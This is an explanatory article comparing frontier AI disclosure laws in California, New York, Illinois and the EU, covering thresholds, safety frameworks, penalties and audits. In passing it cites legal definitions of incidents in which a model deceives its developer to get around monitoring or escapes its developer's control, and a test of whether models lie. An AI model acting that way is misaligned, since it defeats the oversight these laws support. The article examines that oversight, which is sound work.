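# How strongly transparency and disclosure duties constrain frontier AI developers

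## What are disclosure duties, and why did lawmakers choose them for frontier AI?

A disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish information or report it to an authority. In AI policy, the term covers laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to notify the government of serious incidents. California enacted the first American law of this kind, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own. SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, but it doesn't set a standard for how safe their models must be. People disagree about how far such a law constrains a company, and about whether it protects the largest developers from smaller competitors.

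### Frontier models and safety frameworks

A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI model that is trained on a broad body of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. A developer can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, but it can estimate beforehand how much computing power the training will take. Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on computing power, for lack of a better measure. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). A company that trains a model above this threshold is a frontier developer, and one whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million is a large frontier developer. Most of the law's requirements apply to large frontier developers.

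A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks in these frameworks, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

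In most frameworks, companies make conditional promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the three earliest detailed frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each company named dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and committed to check whether its models were approaching capabilities that could enable catastrophic harm. As a model nears such a threshold, the company is supposed to add protections, including tighter security for the model's weights, the trained numbers a thief would need to run it.

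*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic applied its framework in 2025. The framework called for stricter safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic set this threshold itself and decided when to act on it. In February it reported a substantial probability that its next model would need the safeguards. In May it added them to that model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

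### The voluntary stage

These frameworks came before any law required them. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among the signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

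The text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) was fairly demanding. Companies were to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risk below those thresholds. They also promised to follow these commitments and be open about how they did so, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. But the text had no penalties and no clause on reporting incidents, and it let companies change their approach as long as they explained the change publicly.

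Some people who welcomed the commitments saw them as a first step. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, said in the UK Government release that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. California's legislators later reasoned in much the same way when they built SB 53 on existing industry practice. In the law's opening findings, they acknowledged that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but objected that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

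### Four duties, often run together

"Transparency law" suggests a single obligation. SB 53 contains four that matter here, and a company can honour some while breaking others.

Under the duty to publish, a large frontier developer must post a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors and its cybersecurity. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that describes the model and summarises the risk assessment. Because the statute uses the verb "describes", a developer breaks this duty if it leaves out a topic, but is unlikely to break it by having a poor approach to one.

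The duty to comply requires the developer to follow its own framework. It is not strictly a disclosure duty, because it governs conduct, but the developer decides what the framework commits it to. If a company promises to hold back every new model until outside experts have tested it for bioweapons risk, releasing one before that testing would break the law. A competitor that promised only to consider outside testing where appropriate would be legally bound to do very little.

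The legislature defined the critical safety incidents that a frontier developer must report, so this duty does not depend on anything the developer has written. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public learns of them only through anonymised annual summaries.

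Finally, a frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one may not misstate its compliance with its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The text in AGORA does not limit this duty to documents the law requires, so it seems to cover blog posts and interviews as well.

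Together, these duties create more legal risk for a company the more its framework promises, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend modest promises. A company that writes a thin framework, follows it and describes it honestly has met every duty except incident reporting, which arises only when something goes wrong. If a company instead writes an ambitious framework and falls short of it, it has broken the duty to comply, and it has probably made a false statement too if it told the public there were no problems.

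Licensing and mandatory safety standards would give developers less discretion than disclosure duties do. Under licensing, a company would need a regulator's permission before it trained or released a model. Under mandatory safety standards, the state would decide which safeguards a model must have, and a company that fell short would break the law even if it had disclosed the shortfall.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

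California first tried an approach much closer to mandatory standards. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models above the same computing threshold that cost more than $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, describes the earlier one. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, the ability to shut the model down completely and reasonable measures against critical harm. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside auditors to check compliance and created a state board to oversee the system. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it,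 or 30 percent for a repeat offence. The public would have received redacted versions of the records, but this was only one of the bill's many requirements.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, which could give the public a false sense of security. He also argued that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and risked curtailing innovation. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable".

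Newsom did not ask for a transparency law in the message. Senator Scott Wiener replied in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments from industry, the alternative then on offer, "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

The turn to disclosure came from the expert group that Newsom convened around the time of the veto. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group argued at length for transparency as a starting point, under the motto "trust but verify", but endorsed no particular bill.

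One argument for disclosure duties is that developers know the most about their models' capabilities and risks. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to tobacco and oil companies that knew their products were harmful while telling the public the science was uncertain. AI developers also disclosed little voluntarily. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on openness, the average was 31 percent for disclosing how they mitigated risks and 15 percent for disclosing their models' effects once in use.

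Lawmakers also faced a problem of timing, since regulators may impose useless rules if they act early and may act too late if they wait for firm evidence. The science of testing AI models is immature, so a legislature that wrote detailed safety standards in 2025 would have had to guess at many of them. Disclosure produces evidence that a later, better-informed rule can use. The group also thought disclosure would cost companies little, because they already produce much of the information internally, and hoped that publishing safety practices would set off a "race to the top" as outsiders noticed which companies were lagging.

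The same authors wrote that transparency alone guarantees neither accountability nor redress. They also discussed the concern about "transparency washing", in which the pursuit of openness replaces real change. As a remedy, they turned to the second half of the motto and called for outside evaluators with legal protection, whistleblower safeguards, and clear standards for judging what companies published.

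SB 53 adopted the expert group's trust in developers more fully than its call to verify their claims. The bill does protect whistleblowers. But according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which called the bill "very light-touch", amendments made to address opponents' concerns removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower provisions. The bill also didn't resolve Newsom's main stated complaint, because it still selects models by size. It adds a test of company revenue, a type of threshold that the expert group had cautioned against because small companies can build powerful models too. Three industry associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, made the same point in their letter to the legislature.

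Newsom signed it anyway, a year to the day after the veto. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the announcement from the Office of the Governor of California, he said that the law struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive. The three leaders of the expert group gave it a measured endorsement there, saying that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report. It seems fair to conclude that the arguments for transparency were sincere and that political feasibility also mattered a lot, since Anthropic backed the bill before it passed and KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* included a statement from Meta that called the law a positive step.

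### Two claims about such laws

Supporters of disclosure duties claim that they cost little and therefore cause little entrenchment, which is the protection a rule gives established firms from competitors. The expert group's point about information that companies already hold supports this claim, as does Anthropic's letter in favour of SB 53. The letter said that the requirements formalised what Anthropic and several other leading developers already did, and it welcomed the exemptions for smaller companies. The industry associations disagreed about the cost, citing a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error and quarterly reports on internal risks that they considered needless, though both burdens would fall mainly on large developers.

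The other claim is that the duties bind weakly because developers write the rules they must follow. There is some evidence that those rules are thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' frameworks against a long list of criteria and found a median score of 18 percent. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored only 54 percent. The criteria are the evaluators' own, and no statute adopts them. A company may also do more than it writes down, but a duty to comply with its framework can enforce only what the framework says.

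Supporters of a disclosure law tend to say that it costs little, and critics that it constrains little, but these claims are compatible and to some degree the same observation. A developer that already tests its models for bioweapons risk, and whose framework promises only that, would need some lawyers' time to comply with SB 53 but would not have to change how it builds models. If the framework also promised to withhold any model that failed the test, the law would be a real constraint, because complying might one day mean giving up a major release. The cost of compliance and the strength of the constraint therefore rise together, and the developer has a large influence over both through what it promises. Anyone who cites SB 53's low cost in its favour has to explain how the law would still constrain developers.

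Disclosure duties that cost companies almost nothing today could still constrain them. A ban on false statements might restrict a dishonest company considerably, even if it places no burden on an honest one. Customers, journalists and courts may also react to what a developer publishes, and estimates of compliance costs would not include that pressure. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. On that view, the law would begin to constrain a company when it wanted to cut back those programmes. How firmly it would do so is less clear, because SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

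## What do the laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU require?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators in both states copied most of SB 53, so the three laws share their thresholds for computing power and revenue, their definition of catastrophic risk and the ten topics a safety framework must cover. The European Union's AI Act covers more models and gives a regulator more power over them, but requires developers to publish less.

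The main terms below come from the following texts: AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, with its Code of Practice.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
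|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same | Presumption above 10²⁵; the Commission can add others |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Any provider of a covered model |
| Safety framework | Public; developer must follow it | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 | To the regulator, under the Code |
| With each new model | Public transparency report | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Technical documentation; public summary of training data |
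| Serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary every three months | Same | Same | Part of the general risk assessment |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year | Notice to the Commission |
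| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a state office for registration | Attorney general; a state agency for registration | European Commission |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later | 2 August 2025; fines a year later |

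### Duties under SB 53

Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer below the revenue threshold need only list its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, and any general restrictions on the model's use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model. The law sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries.

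The framework must cover the company's own organisation as well as its models. The ten topics include how the developer reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house, how it makes sure staff follow the framework, and what would cause it to update the document. It must review the document at least once a year. The framework can ignore dangers that fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, such as the risk from a model providing information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

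New York requires frameworks to cover the same topics as California does, but a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, while a California framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two states' frameworks as identical, and companies will probably publish one document for both. Still, New York's attorney general could cite this difference in wording to challenge a vague two-sentence entry, an argument unavailable to California's attorney general.

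SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Sharing a model mainly so that someone else can help develop or test it doesn't count. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months, perhaps to write code or do research, without publishing a report on it. A large frontier developer must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This wording requires the company to report the assessments it has made, but not to make any. That obligation has to come from the company's own framework, which must describe how it assesses risks from internal use. New York and Illinois have a similar reporting duty, but a developer there needs the regulator's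 agreement to depart from the three-month schedule.

Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 gives no agency a routine right to inspect the full version, although the attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

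Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A company can be penalized for breaching any of the law's four main duties or for failing to submit an internal-use summary. The law does not specify how to count violations. If a company skips a promised test on five models, a court might count one violation or five, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $5 million.

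SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. New York and Illinois also copied this limit. In California, an employee who works on critical safety risks can sue any frontier developer, including a smaller one, that retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

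### Which models count: a worked example

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are kinds of later training that adjust how a model behaves. Under SB 53, the company has to add these together, and the total of 7.5 × 10²⁵ is below the compute threshold. If this is its only model, the company is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the law, even though its revenue is four times the threshold for a large frontier developer.

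The company then starts to train a second model, B, planning to use 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It becomes a frontier developer as soon as training starts, because the definition includes anyone who has begun to train a model and intends to use that much computing power. Its revenue makes it a large frontier developer. It must now publish a framework and follow it, submit summaries of any internal-use assessments, report critical safety incidents and give its safety staff a way to raise concerns anonymously. These duties apply to the company whether or not it ever releases B. The definition has no end date, so the company seems to remain a frontier developer even if it goes back to training smaller models.

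However, most of these duties concern only the company's frontier models, and A still isn't one. The framework doesn't have to cover A, and the company can release A without a transparency report. The law encourages the company to report incidents involving A but doesn't require it to. If the company later gives A another 3 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.05 × 10²⁶ and A becomes a frontier model. The company then has to publish a transparency report by the time it releases the new version.

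A third model, C, is harder to classify. Suppose the company trains C from scratch on text generated by B, a technique called distillation, using 8 × 10²⁵ operations. C may inherit much of B's ability, but SB 53 counts only the computing power used for the original training run and later changes to the model. It does not mention the computing power used to train B or generate the text, so C appears to fall outside the definition. New York's first version of RAISE had a clause covering some distilled models, but the final version does not.

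In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Kaplan counted training the same way SB 53 does, the law required no transparency reports for those models, though Anthropic could still publish them voluntarily. Anthropic remains a large frontier developer with a framework to follow as long as it has trained or started to train at least one model above the threshold. However, the law requires it to apply that framework only to models above the threshold.

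Outsiders can't easily check whether a model is covered. The law doesn't require a developer to disclose how much computing power it used, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. If a developer left a model out of its transparency reports for a lawful reason, readers would have no official figure to confirm that reason.

SB 53's whistleblower rules also cover smaller models, because they refer to catastrophic risk from a frontier developer's *foundation* models, with no minimum computing power. An employee at the company in the example could therefore report a danger from A with legal protection, even though the company would not have to publish anything about A. Illinois protects similar employees, but its definition of catastrophic risk refers only to frontier models.

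Counting later training towards a model's total also raises a problem for companies that build on other developers' models. If a start-up fine-tunes a freely available model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the modified model seems to count as a frontier model, because the total includes the original run. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", or intends to use, which suggests that only the start-up's own small share counts when deciding whether it is a frontier developer. Illinois left those words out, so the answer there is less certain.

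California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update these definitions. It has to consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that they are covered. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the threshold.

### New York's two versions

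New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the bill on 19 December after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

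The June bill covered companies based on their computing costs for training frontier models, with a threshold of $100 million. It required them to write and publish a "safety and security protocol", which overlaps heavily with the later framework. It also banned them from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar ban.

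The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one. The new article bars the release of a model as too dangerous only if the company's own framework promises to withhold it. The legislature kept an opening finding that safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but that finding creates no duty the attorney general can enforce.

The difference would matter most for a developer that followed its own rules and still released something dangerous. The attorney general could have argued under the June bill that the release itself was illegal, but under the final law she would have to find a missing document, a late report, a false statement or a broken promise. On a literal reading, the June bill's ban may have been in force for about a week. It was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after the bill became law, and Hochul signed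 the replacement on 27 March.

The first version of the act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final version also lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but the reports now go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The original recipients were the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*.

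In other respects the final law is stronger than the bill it replaced. According to the National Law Review, the first version banned only *knowingly* false or misleading statements, and only in documents the law required. The final law has California's wider ban instead.

The Department of Financial Services office can also write rules, so New York can expand its disclosure duties without a new statute. This may turn out to be the most important difference from California. The office may consider requiring further reports or publications if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The law's examples include giving more information after an incident and sending frameworks directly to the office. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services has a much narrower power to decide which federal incident-reporting rules a company can follow instead of the state's.

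New York's one remaining condition on operating is a filing requirement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its major owners and three contacts, and contains nothing about safety unless the office asks for more. The company also pays a share of the office's running costs. If a developer fails to file, the office can hold a hearing and fine it $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public will be able to see which developers accept that the law covers them.

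Registration opened on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a blog post that drew on the governor's announcement. A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would go further by requiring independent audits by state-licensed auditors, and might limit the computing power that AI companies use, according to Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety*.

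### The Illinois audit

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The rules on registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection take effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements follow in January 2028. The section on transparency reports has no date, so it presumably also applies from 2027. For that first year, Illinois would require companies to summarize risk assessments made under their frameworks without requiring them to have a framework. This gap should matter little, since California and New York will both require one.

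A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

The audit covers compliance with an entire section of the statute, which contains the framework requirements, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. Morrison Foerster describes it more narrowly, as an audit of the framework requirements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. The law also doesn't require the auditor to judge whether a framework is strict enough, so a company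 that follows a lenient one can pass.

The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company has published and any other material it reasonably needs, although the company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the premises. The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency may request access to the report, but that version can also be redacted. A company that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that breaks its framework.

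Following a future federal system could also satisfy more of SB 315 than of the California and New York laws. In those two states, a company that follows an approved federal rule satisfies only the state's rules on incidents. In Illinois, it would satisfy the whole act, as long as the federal system included comparable independent audits.

California's SB 53 and Illinois's law both require an anonymous reporting channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates for the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's channel as going beyond California's. New York's article has no whistleblower provisions. Connecticut has adopted protections similar to those in California and Illinois, at the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

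### The EU's AI Act

One chapter of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, roughly what the American laws call foundation models. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those with capabilities advanced enough to cause serious harm across the European market. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

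Under the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duty to mitigate is the main difference from SB 53. It applies whether or not a company has promised anything, so a provider that wrote a weak framework and followed it could still break European law. But the act barely specifies how much mitigation is enough and leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice.

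Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework, defines in advance the levels of risk it will accept, and does not go ahead with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. Before putting a model on the market, it gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model and its risks. The company still sets many of its own thresholds, as it does in California, but a regulator reads the full analysis and can question it. The public sees less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

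The duties in the act apply whether or not a company signs the voluntary code. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to show this some other way. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act.

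These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and models placed on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million for providers with a turnover of up to €500 million and 3 percent of turnover for larger ones, which would be €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. None of the three state laws lets an official issue such an order.

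Because the EU's threshold is lower, the company in the earlier example would have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of Model A, which has 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations and needs no transparency report in California. Model C would probably qualify as well. Its own training took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and under the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, computing power used to generate synthetic training data also counts.

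## Can a developer comply by writing a weak framework?

For the most part, a developer can comply with California's SB 53 by writing a weak framework, because no state official can reject a framework for being too lenient. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to promise and how long they keep those promises in place.

### What the law leaves open

Of the ten topics a framework must address, those on capability thresholds and safeguards bear most directly on how safe a model must be. The text in AGORA describes the thresholds as those "used by the large frontier developer", so the company decides which capabilities to measure, which tests to run and what result counts as dangerous. The statute doesn't name any safeguard that a dangerous result must trigger.

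Developers have similar discretion on the remaining topics. For example, a developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but it doesn't have to adopt any particular one.

A weak framework also makes the transparency report less informative, because the report only has to summarize risk assessments conducted under the framework. If the framework commits the company to one test, the report only has to summarize that test.

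SB 53 sets a minimum standard for frameworks, though probably a low one. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The attorney general could argue that a page of principles with no procedures does not meet this definition, so the company has failed to publish a compliant document. That argument would be much harder to make against a 30-page framework full of lenient procedures.

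### A testable clause and a vague one

Suppose two companies address the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The first company puts this clause in its framework:

> Before releasing a frontier model, we will have an outside laboratory send it 500 requests for help with biological weapons. We will not release the model unless its safeguards block at least 99 percent of them.

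The second company writes:

> We assess whether our frontier models could meaningfully assist with biological weapons. We involve outside experts where appropriate and apply safeguards we consider sufficient to keep the risk acceptable.

Each company then runs the 500 requests in-house, finds that its safeguards block 470 of them, or 94 percent, and releases its model a week later.

The attorney general would need little more than the test record and the release date to make a case against the first company, and wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous. The company promised to use an outside laboratory and didn't. It also let 30 requests through when its own clause allowed five.

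The second company has a good defence. It assessed the model, decided that outside experts weren't appropriate and considered its safeguards sufficient. To win, the attorney general would have to show that the company skipped the assessment, or that the people responsible didn't believe the safeguards were sufficient. Internal messages might prove that, but the state would have to obtain them first. Without the words "we consider", the state could at least argue that a court should decide what counts as sufficient, probably after hearing experts on both sides.

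Real frameworks are often worded more like the second clause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them. An enforcer could prove that OpenAI had bypassed this process, but would struggle to prove that the remaining risk was too large.

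A precise clause can still be lenient. Until June 2026, xAI's framework required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie, before it could be released. An enforcer could have checked that easily, but a model that lied in 45 percent of cases would have passed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, found that xAI then replaced this threshold with a general statement about deciding whether risks are acceptable.

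### The incentive to be vague

In the example, the two companies ran the same test, got the same result and exposed the public to the same risk. Only the company that made the clearer promise faces a penalty. It could have avoided the penalty by testing properly or, with less work, by using the other company's vaguer clause.

The fine is unlikely to be a company's main worry, because the maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company large enough to face it. A public finding that the company broke its own safety rules might harm it more. Specific promises also help outside critics. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish.

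There is some direct evidence that a legal minimum can lead companies to promise less. Microsoft's first framework committed it to discuss possible improvements every six months. In February 2026 the company changed this to at least every 12 months, and explained in its changelog that it was aligning with regulatory obligations, according to Zhu. SB 53 requires a review once a year. This is a small change to an internal meeting schedule.

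The two highest-scoring companies in the framework study described below have also written separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025, alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and said it covers California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI said its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk processes to released models and only "in some cases" to internal use.

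If a company has both a compliance document and an older policy, it is unclear which one SB 53 requires it to follow. If only the compliance document counts, the company can leave its ambitious promises in the older policy, where breaking them carries no penalty. The attorney general could argue that the older policy also fits the statute's broad definition of a framework. Either way, the ban on false statements should apply to what the company tells the public about both documents.

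A company may have better reasons than legal caution for writing loosely. If it doesn't yet know how to measure a risk, a precise threshold may turn out to be wrong, and it would then have to follow a bad rule or break a good-faith promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 study that found a median score of 18 percent, distinguishes between using a framework to learn how to manage unfamiliar risks, which calls for flexibility, and using it to let outsiders hold the company to account, which calls for commitments they can verify. The study judged existing frameworks better suited to learning, but legislators gave such documents a legal role better suited to accountability.

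### How specific are the published frameworks?

The 2025 study is the most detailed assessment of this question. Researchers at SaferAI scored 12 companies from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted the scores by importance. A firm commitment ("we will") earned more than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it.

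*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* put Anthropic first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. The Emirati company G42 scored 24 percent, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, xAI and NVIDIA 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 percent on describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. They did much worse at defining what would count as safe enough. No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. The 99 percent clause in the example above is therefore stricter in form than anything these companies had published.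 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

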